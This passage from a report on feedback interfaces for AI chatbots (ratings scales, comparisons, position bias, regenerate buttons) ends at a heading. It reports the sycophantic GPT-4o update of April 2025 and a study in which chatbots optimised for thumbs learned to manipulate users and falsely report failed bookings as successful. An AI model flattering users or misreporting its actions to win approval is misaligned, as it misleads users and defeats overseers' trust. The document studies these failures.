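Thumbs drew only about four percentage points more ratings than stars, far less than the threefold increase at Netflix, and rating times did not differ significantly between the two scales. These participants had agreed to rate things, so they rarely skipped a rating even when the scale was awkward. The share for "like" was low because people who disliked an item had nothing to press.

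Rating an AI answer is more like rating a product review than a remembered film, because the user has to read it first. In the review task, reading took up most of the time, and users took only about a quarter longer in total with the slowest scale than with the fastest. Replacing stars with thumbs should therefore save a small part of the user's total effort on a long chatbot answer, though the saving may still matter to someone who has finished reading and is about to leave.

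Finer scales have advantages that a count of ratings doesn't show. Sparling and Sen summarise psychological research which found that people answer most consistently on scales of five to ten points. They also describe a film-rating experiment by Cosley and colleagues that compared a two-point scale, a six-point scale and five stars with half-star steps. Users liked the stars best, and there was some evidence that finer scales improved the site's recommendations. The two-point scale also pushed ratings upwards, according to Sami's lecture notes (*Lecture 11*, 2009). One possible reason is that people who find a film merely adequate round it up to a "like".

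Thumbs ratings can hide the difference between two good models. Suppose model A's answers are 20% bad, 60% adequate and 20% excellent, and model B's are 20% bad, 20% adequate and 60% excellent. If users round adequate answers up, both models get 80% thumbs-up. If users instead give one, three and five stars to bad, adequate and excellent answers, model A averages 3.0 and model B 3.8. Netflix had a similar problem and later added a "two thumbs up" button because a single thumb could express only mild enthusiasm, according to TechRadar's *Netflix 'two thumbs up' rating is just the start of personalization changes*. Asking users to choose between two answers can also separate good answers from better ones.

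In the eBay interviews about AI features, users responded poorly to a five-star scale. It seemed unclear what the rating covered, and one user complained of "too many shades of gray". Frik and colleagues therefore recommend a thumbs up or down. Their advice is sound for a team that mainly wants to find failures, but they did not test whether thumbs identify the better of two answers as well as stars do.

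### Labels, layout and scores already on display

Any scale with more than two points needs labels, and people use the labels to work out what the question means. Schwarz and colleagues showed this in *Rating Scales* (1991) by asking German adults how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. On a scale from −5 to 5 with the same words at each end, only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, from −5 to 0. People take a low positive number to mean little success, but a negative one to mean failure. If a company replaced its chatbot's 0-to-10 rating scale with one from −5 to 5, approval might therefore rise with no change in the model.

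Layout has similar effects. *Spacing, Position, and Order* (Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad, 2004) describes rules of thumb that people use to interpret web surveys. People take the visual middle of a scale to be the typical answer, expect the top item to be the best, and assume that items placed close together are related. In one experiment, some people saw eight related questions in a single grid, and others saw the same questions on eight separate screens. The grid made their answers more strongly correlated. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to several questions move together, was about 0.62 in the grid and 0.51 on separate screens.

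Asking users to rate an answer's accuracy, tone and usefulness in one grid may make the three ratings more alike than users' actual opinions. An analyst might then conclude that friendly answers are also accurate. Separate screens reduce this risk but take longer to complete.

In *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales* (2007), Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad found that answers moved towards the high end when the two ends of a scale had different hues, but that this effect disappeared when every point had a verbal label. Verbal labels on all five stars would therefore be a simple precaution, although these experiments used ordinary survey questions, not ratings of AI answers.

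Seeing a rating can shift a user's own rating towards it. Cosley and colleagues' *Is seeing believing?* (2003) reports experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In the first, users re-rated films, and beside some of them the site displayed a "prediction" that the researchers had set above or below the user's earlier rating. According to Sami, about 60% of re-ratings normally matched the original, and more did when the displayed prediction was accurate. When it was wrong, users tended to move towards it, and some changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse (Innovations Report, *Good ratings gone bad*).

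In a second experiment, users rated films that they had never rated on the site. Some saw predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered, while a control group saw the site's actual predictions. Ratings again followed the predictions shown. Users who saw inaccurate predictions did sense that something was wrong, since they were less satisfied with the site, but their ratings still shifted.

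In the laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the displayed score still moved their ratings, so faded memories of old films can't fully explain the effect. Larger shifts in the score moved ratings further, and the size of the effect depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested different ways of displaying the score. Graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but no design removed the effect.

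Seeing an existing score can bias a person's rating. The risk is greater in tools for paid annotators than in chatbots, which rarely display other people's votes beside an answer. A designer might add a predicted score or a colleague's rating to an annotation tool to speed up the work. If a reward model gives an answer 4.5 out of 5 and the annotator sees that number first, the new label partly repeats the model's score. Training the reward model on that label would then reinforce the model's errors. The tool should hide such scores until the annotator has submitted a rating.

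### Menus of reasons

After a thumbs-down, many products offer a list of possible complaints. Unlike the thumb alone, the list can show whether the user objected to a wrong date or a long-winded answer, but only if they read it. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick explains why users often don't in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). A careful respondent interprets the question, searches their memory, forms a judgement and finds the option that matches it. People who lack the energy for this settle for an acceptable answer, which Krosnick calls satisficing. They may take the first reasonable option, agree with whatever the question proposes or say "don't know". Satisficing is more likely when the question is hard, the person finds such thinking difficult or they have little motivation.

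Krosnick and Alwin tested how the order of options affects people's choices in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987). Interviewers in a large American survey handed people a card listing 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners, and asked for the three most important. Some people received the list in the opposite order. People chose qualities more often when they were near the top of the card, and this effect appeared mainly among those with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. Krosnick and Alwin expected people to favor the last options in lists read aloud, because those are the freshest in memory, so a voice assistant may need different precautions from a screen.

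A small amount of satisficing can change which complaint looks most common. Suppose 1,000 people press thumbs-down and open a menu of eight reasons. Of these, 200 object mainly to errors and 200 to length, but one person in ten picks the first option regardless of their complaint. If "Inaccurate" is at the top, it gets 280 clicks and "Too long" gets 180. Swapping the two options reverses these totals. Randomizing the order removes the false difference, giving each about 193 clicks. Designers can randomize the order for each user and then keep it fixed, so regular users don't have to search the menu every time.

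This is a reason to doubt one of the eBay guidelines. Frik and colleagues recommend tracking which reasons people select and moving the popular ones to the top. That saves users time, but a reason that is popular partly because it is listed first would then stay at the top, and its count would seem to justify keeping it there.

The findings on menu wording are more useful for anyone who needs clean labels. Employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate" and didn't know what "Being lazy" meant as a description of an AI answer. Users who picked "Stereotyping or bias" also picked "Offensive or inappropriate", and most took "Unsafe" to mean physical danger. The recommended menu therefore combines some categories, with "Offensive or biased" as one option. Users will understand that more easily, but a team that needs to count biased answers separately from offensive ones will have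 to read the comments.

Forms can miss some of a user's reasons as well as confuse them. Some products accepted only one reason per answer. The eBay prototype accepted several, but most of its users were unsure of this or assumed they could pick only one. The heading "Do you have any other feedback?" led some to think the text box below it was only for problems missing from the list. Requests for negative feedback were almost universal among the 32 products, while requests for positive feedback were rarer or less detailed. A team using such data would learn much more about what to remove from its product's answers than about what to keep.

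Frik and colleagues turned these observations into guidelines for a standard form:

- Put high-contrast thumbs directly below the answer, visible without hovering or a long press.
- Offer six to eight short reasons for both positive and negative ratings, plus "Other", and allow several choices.
- Make reasons and comments optional, and let users send the thumb alone.
- Confirm that the feedback has arrived, and allow a few seconds to withdraw it.
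- Use the same form on phones and on the web.
- Explain beside the send button who will see the feedback and how the company will use it.

The third guideline protects the data most directly because it keeps the ratings of users who would otherwise give up at the menu. Some of the eBay users suggested making the reasons compulsory so that the company would learn more, but that would give fuller records from a smaller and more motivated group.

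The study measured whether people could find, understand and comfortably use a form. It did not compare their ratings with an independent check of the answers, so it can't establish that the recommended form produces more accurate labels. Its user tests were also small. All 13 participants noticed thumbs placed below the answer, but there would be about a 5% chance of that result even if one user in five normally overlooked them. The participants were all eBay users aged 36 to 70, and all the expert assessors worked for eBay, which funded the research and plans to use a version of the prototype. Researchers from outside eBay led the design and conduct of the study.

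### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a well-designed form can mislead a company that treats approval as proof of quality. The best-documented case is an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. According to OpenAI's longer account, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

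OpenAI trains its models on a mix of rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when the team assessed it separately.

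The combined model did well overall in automated tests before launch, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares some users' reactions to a new version with other users' reactions to the old one. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time, and the company had no pre-launch test for it. Managers decided to launch the model because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' concerns.

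The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced by early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every chat, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is much surer of what happened than of why:

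| What OpenAI states as fact | What it believes or calls likely |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs | The changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check |
| User feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers | This probably amplified the shift in this case |
| Automated tests and the A/B test looked favourable | Each of the changes may have contributed |
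| Memory worsened sycophancy in some cases | No evidence that memory increases it broadly |

OpenAI's account gives no figures for the weight placed on thumbs ratings or the size of the A/B test result. It also doesn't mention training a model with every change except the thumbs reward, the obvious way to measure that reward's effect. Reports that thumbs ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic therefore make a stronger claim than OpenAI did.

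A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings, among other things. If training had taught the model to win those ratings through flattery, the test would have counted the flattery as an improvement, however many people took part. The testers' impressions were useful because they were a different kind of measurement.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a release. Volunteers may notice problems that a small A/B test misses, but their ratings should be treated with the same caution as any other self-selected feedback.

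### The button, the weight or the users' wishes

One explanation is that users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down aren't asked whether an answer is true or good for them, so they can honestly approve of flattery. OpenAI still found these ratings useful and noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because users can give one to an answer for being correct or for being pleasing.

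A second explanation is that the thumbs reward has too much weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on a company's main reward and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up if the user rates it, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. If the total reward is the main score plus w times the chance of a thumbs-up, the honest answer gets 0.8 + 0.6w and the flattering one gets 0.5 + 0.9w. The honest answer gets the higher reward when w is below 1. At w = 0.5, it gets 1.10 and the flattering answer gets 0.95, but at w = 2, it gets 2.0 and the flattering answer gets 2.3.

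A better question would make a higher weight safe. If the form asked "Was this advice sound?" and the chances of a positive rating became 70% and 80%, the flattering answer would win only when w was above 3, so the question and the weight have to be judged together. Meta's experiment with hearts is evidence that the weight matters, because the repeated goodbyes came from the version with the higher weight.

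The third explanation is that the users meant what they clicked. Some people want encouragement more than criticism, and rewording the question won't change the ratings of someone who knowingly wants flattery. The company then has to decide whether to provide it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so by its own standard it should have overruled those ratings. Its account fits a mixture of all three explanations, but OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give the ratings and whether to launch.

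In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots with thumbs from simulated users, played by other language models, as the main target. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive. One that handled bookings learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally, so an average over all users would hardly have revealed the problem. Simulated users may be more gullible than real ones, and commercial models are also trained on other rewards that can counteract thumbs, so the experiment doesn't show how often this behaviour occurs in practice.

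*Who's in Charge?* found that real users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with Claude that might distort their beliefs, values or actions than to other conversations. The comparison includes only rated conversations, so part of the difference could reflect who chose to rate, but the result still suggests that a thumbs-up doesn't guarantee good advice.

Users rated conversations less favourably than usual when they appeared to have acted on the chatbot's judgements about their values or on messages it had written for them. Some of these users expressed regret, which supports asking for a rating again later. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. Asking later can reveal mistakes that users have since discovered, but the company has to check the answers itself to find mistakes that users still believe.

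## Showing two answers side by side

When a screen shows two answers to the same request, users can compare them directly instead of judging each against their own standard. But users have twice as much to read, their votes don't show whether either answer was good, and one answer has to come first.

### Rating one answer or comparing two

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses votes instead of scores because getting so many people to follow one grading standard is hard. Voting cancels out differences in strictness. If a harsh judge gives two answers 2 and 3 out of 5 and a lenient judge gives them 4 and 5, their scores differ, but both would vote for the second answer.

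Such differences can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetics, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of the items, while another did so for 81%. Annotators agreed more when they compared pairs. Each person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

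Ratings and comparisons don't always favour the same answer, however. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also asked people to compare these answers in pairs, either choosing the better one or calling them equal. The ratings and the choice gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. People gave denser answers higher ratings but cared more about accuracy when comparing.

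The 58% includes every case in which two answers had equal ratings but one of them won the comparison. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) has data that can separate these cases from reversals. In the study, 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course rated answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers or picked neither. Across 720 pairs, an annotator's ratings and choice matched 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, only one of the two formats showed a preference. In the remaining 12%, the annotator rated one answer higher but chose the other.

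Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparing answers produces more reliable data than rating them. Two annotators agreed 59% of the time when choosing and 54% when rating. After correcting for chance agreement, the two formats were almost equal, with a kappa of 0.40 for choosing and 0.38 for rating (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The aesthetics study used different judges and material, so the advantage of comparing probably depends on the task.

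Some of the mismatch between formats is ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated 75 comparisons in a second session preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. That is not far above the 60% match between two different formats, although the measures aren't identical. People chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first marked it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had marked it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested models only on the strong preferences, but with so few repeats, the gap between the two rates could be due to chance.

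The feedback format can also affect which training method looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of several answers from the same chatbot. When people compared the selected answers with a reference answer, those chosen by the comparison-trained model beat the original chatbot's by 11.2 percentage points, and those chosen by the rating-trained model beat them by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the leads were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. The reversal is slight, but when a company trains and tests with the same format, its results may partly reflect that match.

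A vote also doesn't show how much better the winner was. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of chatbot answers on a slider from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden, and then named a winner or a tie. When they named a winner, the typical gap between the ratings was 34 points among people who read the answers and 20 points among people who heard the same words as speech. The average gap for a tie was below 4 points in both groups. Readers and listeners favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as expected by chance. Votes on written answers may therefore be poor training data for a voice assistant.

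Designers can ask users directly how strongly they prefer one answer over the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes earlier systems that did this with a slider or strength labels, and proposes inferring strength from data already recorded alongside each choice. The inference requires no extra effort from users, but it is accurate only to the extent that those data reflect how strongly users felt.

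*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares six feedback screens in a study written up in 2022. The 360 participants gave feedback to a program that either shortened news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. The program changed its settings after each round of feedback until the participant was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds. People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than people who compared two, and took longer to judge each result.

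For most such systems, Ou and colleagues recommend a third design, in which users place several results on a labelled scale, with ties allowed. This records both the order of the results and the distance between them. Participants' ratings and the program's estimates of their satisfaction generally favoured this design, but automatic measures of summary quality showed few differences. Comparing two results was still better for quick decisions. The program also used different methods to learn from different kinds of feedback, so the learning method varied along with the screens.

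Comparisons can show which of two models users prefer, but not how good either one is. Two models that each fail on 5% of requests can split the votes evenly, and so can two that each fail on 60%. A company that collects only votes needs some ratings or factual checks as well.

### When neither answer wins

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any request and gets two answers side by side. The visitor can vote for one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The French government's comparison site, compar:IA, also lets visitors mark individual messages as good or bad, which can help explain their vote on the whole conversation.

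A forced choice, with no "tie" or "both are bad" button, produces a winner even when the user has no preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) demonstrates the problem using AI judges. Two models scored pairs of answers almost identically, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale, but still picked winners when asked to choose. On many questions, their choices flipped when the researchers repeated the comparison. People may behave differently, but someone with no preference still has to choose, and picking the first answer is an easy way to do it.

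Some people avoid a forced choice if they can. All six of Ou and colleagues' screens had an "I don't know" option. In the summary task, people who had to rank results without ties used it more often than people who were allowed ties. Removing the tie button may therefore turn some ties into missing answers instead of real preferences.

Ties are also evidence that two models are close. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, the median tie rate for closely matched models was 21.1%, and ties became rarer as the gap between models grew. Many analysts simply drop them. Take 100 votes with 45 for model A, 35 for model B and 20 ties:

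| Treatment of ties | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 56% |
| Give each model half a vote | 55% |
| Count them all against A | 45% |

A's lead looks slightly larger when ties are dropped than when each tie counts as half a vote for each model. The paper calls dropping ties a best case for telling models apart. An analyst who drops ties should report how many there were.

A vote of "both are bad" means something different from a tie between two good answers, but analyses often ignore the difference. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where users compare programs written by two models. The site has a separate button for each vote, but its ranking treats them alike. That makes sense for a ranking, which depends only on the differences between models. A developer looking for failures should count them separately, because a request on which both models failed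 is a good place to start.

Published datasets often leave out both kinds of response. Bansal and colleagues removed "equal" judgements before training on comparisons because their method could not learn from them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites with all ties removed. Training on such data makes it seem that users always had a preference.

Tie buttons bring back some of the differences in personal style that comparisons are meant to remove. In the aesthetics study, one annotator never declared a tie and another declared one 25.7% of the time. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group, perhaps because they used the button to avoid hard decisions. This is a reason to check each annotator's tie rate, but not to remove the button, since a forced choice would only hide the uncertainty.

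### Hidden names and simultaneous display

Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that visitors can't vote based on a company's reputation. Visitors could get around this by asking a model who made it, so Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". Visitors may still recognise a model by its style. Hiding the names also doesn't reduce the appeal of long or heavily formatted answers, which the site's style control tries to adjust for.

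Response speed can influence votes too. If one answer appears several seconds before the other, users may settle on it and vote before they have properly considered the other. BigCodeArena prevents this by waiting until both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running, then showing the two results together for users to try out.

Running the programs lets users judge how well they work, rather than only how convincing the code looks. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of a request for a photo gallery website. The two models' code looks equally plausible, but on screen one gallery works well and the other falls short.

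Showing both answers at the same time has two drawbacks. Users can't reward a model for being fast, so the ranking leaves out speed, which they care about. They also have to wait for the slower answer in each pair, which gives them more time to leave. Pairs that include a slow model may therefore collect fewer votes, so the design can add selection bias even though it removes one source of framing bias.

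Filters applied after the vote can also add selection bias. BigCodeArena collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, but its ranking uses only 4,731 votes, from conversations with at least two turns in which code was run. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* keeps only votes from users who spent between 60 seconds and ten minutes with the websites. These rules remove careless votes, but the 60-second minimum also removes votes from people who needed only 20 seconds to see that a page was broken.

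### The top completion in Copilot Arena

The clearest evidence on position comes from a coding tool. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free autocomplete extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It shows two suggested completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one, and the extension counts either action as a vote. A programmer who wants neither just keeps typing.

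This makes voting part of normal work, so the votes come from real tasks. It also means the log can't show whether a programmer thought both suggestions were bad, thought they were about equal, or had already moved on. Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions.

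As precautions, Chi and colleagues put the two completions in random order, waited for both to finish before showing either, and revealed the models' names only after the vote. If the completions were identical, the extension showed one copy.

Users had to wait for both completions, and the longer they waited, the less likely they were to accept either one. The team therefore paired fast models more often, while still giving every pair some chance of appearing. This cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds, and every model still received at least 2,000 votes. The votes still come disproportionately from moments when both models responded quickly.

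Users chose the top completion 86% of the time, even though the order was random. To check whether people were pressing Tab by reflex, Chi and colleagues looked at how long they took to choose. The median was 6 seconds for the top completion, which the researchers took as a sign that the choice was not automatic, and 9 seconds for the bottom one, which suggested more deliberation.

They then measured how similar the two completions were by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Users who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were more alike, as people would if they were looking for small differences. Users who chose the top one showed no such pattern.

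### Habit, effort or a real comparison

Because the order was random, the top and bottom completions were equally good on average, so users who judged only the code would have chosen each about half the time. The other 36 percentage points of the 86% must come from how the screen presented the completions.

Habit is one likely cause. Programmers who had used other autocomplete tools were used to seeing one suggestion and pressing Tab to accept it. The median decision time of 6 seconds makes a pure reflex unlikely for most votes, but users could still have read one short suggestion, decided it would do and never looked at the other. Among people who chose the top completion, decision time showed no link to how similar the two completions were, which fits this explanation better than careful comparison.

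Effort probably contributed too. Shift+Tab takes two keys instead of one, and reading a second completion takes longer than pressing either shortcut. It is sensible for someone trying to finish a line of code to accept the first adequate suggestion. This is the satisficing that Krosnick described in surveys, and it means the vote records which completion was good enough rather than which was better.

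Because Tab always selected the top completion, the votes can't be used to separate the effect of the key from the effect of position. Other studies suggest that people don't generally prefer whichever answer comes first. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, but this small lead seems to reflect quality, because they had also rated the first answers higher when judging each answer alone. When Broukhim and colleagues showed answers one after the other, people rated the later one about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

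An older experiment also found a preference for the last item. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. A company therefore can't rule out position bias by asking users about it.

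For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they searched with Google. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one much more often. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results for some students, those students looked further down the list, but they still clicked highly placed results more often than the results' relevance justified.

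Google users had good reason to trust the top result, because Google normally put the best one there. Copilot Arena's users may have brought the same expectation with them, although they had no such reason to trust the top completion. Eye-tracking could show how many of them ever read the bottom completion, which can't be determined from keystrokes and decision times.

### What random order does and doesn't fix

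Random order prevents a model from winning just because its answer is always on top, but it doesn't make people compare the answers, and votes cast without a comparison still dilute the result. Such votes could be common. In Copilot Arena, the top completion won 86% of the votes. That would happen if 72% of voters always took the top completion and the other 28% ignored position, splitting evenly between top and bottom (72% + 14% = 86%). The 72% is an assumption chosen to fit the 86% figure.

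Now let model A be truly better than model B, so that people who compare them choose A 70% of the time. The 72% who always take the top one give A half their votes, because A is on top half the time. A's measured win rate is:

0.72 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.556, or 55.6%

A still wins, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5.6, or 28% of its true size. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores falls from 0.85 to 0.22.

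More votes can make up for the smaller lead. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so measuring a lead that is 28% as large with the same relative precision takes about 1/0.28², or 13, times as many votes. (At a true win rate of 70%, it takes closer to 15 times as many, because votes close to an even split vary slightly more.) Using the multiplier of 13, Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes would give about the same relative precision as 900 votes from people who compared the two completions. An analyst who records which completion was on top can recover some of the lost precision by adding a position term to the regression.

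The extra votes would bring the estimate closer to 55.6%, not to 70%. To recover the true rate, the analyst has to know what share of voters compared the completions, and that share may vary from group to group. If only 40% of Python programmers always took the top completion, the same 70% preference would appear as 62% among them. A's lead would look more than twice as large among Python programmers as among the programmers in the first example, even though its completions were no better in Python.

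Reward models face a related problem because they learn from individual choices. Under the same assumptions, 36% of votes go to the completion that the user would have rejected after comparing the two. Showing the completions in random order stops these mistakes from favouring one model, but each mistake still gives the reward model a wrong label for that pair.

### Keeping only votes for the bottom completion

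In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem by discarding every vote for the top completion. They were testing whether AI judges share programmers' preferences, and reasoned that someone who chose the bottom completion had probably considered both. If people chose the bottom completion at Copilot Arena's overall rate, this filter would keep about 14% of the votes, or about 1,600 of the 11,604.

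Some evidence suggests that the remaining votes were meaningful. On 30 of these code completions, the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original user 83.3% of the time, compared with 70% for chatbot answers about code and 66.7% for edits that programmers had requested. But 30 examples is a small sample, the tasks differ, and Mittal and colleagues give no matching figure for votes for the top completion.

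Whether the filter gives the right win rate depends on why people choose the top completion. If 72% of them always choose it and the rest ignore position, the filter removes all the uninformative votes. Model A then wins 70% of the remaining votes, which is its true rate.

But the 86% has another possible explanation. Perhaps every user compares the completions but gives the top one a head start, equal to about 1.8 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Between equally good completions, the top one would again win 86% of the time. The filter would now exaggerate A's lead, because only a clearly better completion could overcome the head start from the bottom position. With a true win rate of 70%, the two explanations give these results:

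| How users choose | A's win rate in all votes | A's win rate in votes for the bottom completion |
|---|---|---|
| 72% always take the top one, the rest ignore position | 55.6% | 70% |
| Everyone compares, with a head start for the top one | 60.5% | 81% |

The filter has other drawbacks. It removes everyone who compared both completions and preferred the top one, and it favours cases in which the top completion had an obvious fault. It also makes the preferred completion the bottom one in every record, so an AI judge that always chose the bottom one would score 100% without reading any code. Mittal and colleagues guarded against this by showing each pair to the judges in both orders and checking whether the verdict stayed the same. Anyone who reuses the filtered data needs to do the same, or shuffle the order before training.

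### A new layout for comparing summaries

Paid annotators have more reason than programmers to read everything on the screen, but layout can affect their work too. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tried to improve a screen on which six trained annotators at Google picked the best of five summaries of an article. The researchers interviewed the annotators about what made the job difficult, then designed a more readable version. Selecting a word in the new version highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries, so annotators could quickly check what a summary covered.

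The annotators judged 500 articles with each screen, and three people judged each article. Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 with the old screen to 0.46 with the new one. The layout may not have caused the drop, because the task had changed as well. On the new screen, annotators chose how many summaries to select and ranked them, which is harder than picking one. They had also used the old screen for six months and had never used the new one. Over the last 100 judgements with the new screen, kappa rose to 0.52, so practice probably explains part of the difference.

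All six annotators described the highlighting as useful, but one never used it, and another accounted for 509 of the 1,836 words selected. Gooding and colleagues suggest that employees may have felt they should praise the new tool. The log of annotators' actions was a better guide than their opinions. In the log, the number of times annotators changed their top choice was also related to how well they agreed, so a team could use such changes to identify difficult comparisons that need another judge.

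## Interpreting the regenerate button

Many chatbots let users who see only one answer request another with a button labeled "Regenerate", "Retry", "Try again" or something similar. People who ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may still use this one, because a single click gets them a new answer. But they press it to get that answer rather than to rate the previous one, so an analyst has to infer what they thought of the previous one.

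### What a press can mean

The same click can follow a bad answer, a good one or no answer at all:

| Why the user pressed | What this implies about the first answer | What else in the log might reveal the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was wrong | It was bad | Little, unless the user also complained |
| The answer was incomplete | It was unfinished | A length limit, or a press of the stop button |
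| The model refused | It depends on whether the model should have refused | The wording of the refusal |
| The answer was dull | It was adequate at best | Little |
| The user wanted variety | Possibly nothing | The type of request, such as names for a cat |
| The connection failed | There was no answer to judge | An error code |

Failed connections can produce meaningless labels. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user describes regularly regenerating answers because of server problems. ChatGPT then asked whether the new response was better or worse, although the first attempt had shown only an error message. The user wanted an "other" option.

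The design of the button also affects what an analyst can learn from it. Amazon's guidelines for designers, Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), recommend that the button resend exactly the same input to the model. The new answer replaces the old one, and the system removes any later messages. Users therefore have a reason not to regenerate an early answer in a long conversation, even if they have just discovered that it was wrong. A forum reply in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?* describes a similar replacement in ChatGPT. When a product keeps both versions, as Gemini does, a user's return to the first one suggests that the second was no better.

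Typing "try again" differs from pressing the regenerate button because the model sees its first answer and the new message before it replies. Typed requests can be ambiguous too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, and then for 20 more. The paper classifies the last message as a "re-attempt without feedback", but the user may have liked the list and wanted it to continue. The coding instructions in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) separate requests to regenerate an answer from requests to continue or clarify it. Analysts can't sort button presses this way because they contain no text.

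### Three ways to label a press

The simplest rule is to label the first answer as bad when a user regenerates it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, a chatbot app, used this rule, giving an answer a 0 if the user regenerated it and a 1 otherwise. The rule needs no second answer, but it gives a 1 to every bad answer that users don't regenerate.

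Another rule is to record the second answer as better than the first. This produces the pairs that a Bradley–Terry model needs, although nobody has compared the two answers. *WildFeedback* made a similar assumption about typed complaints. It labelled the answer that drew the complaint as worse, and a new answer from GPT-4, written to suit the user's apparent preferences, as better.

The third option is to ask users whether the new answer is better, worse or the same, as ChatGPT did in 2023. This gives the analyst a real judgement, but only from users who reply, and they can compare the answers properly only if they read both.

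### Why the second answer usually wins

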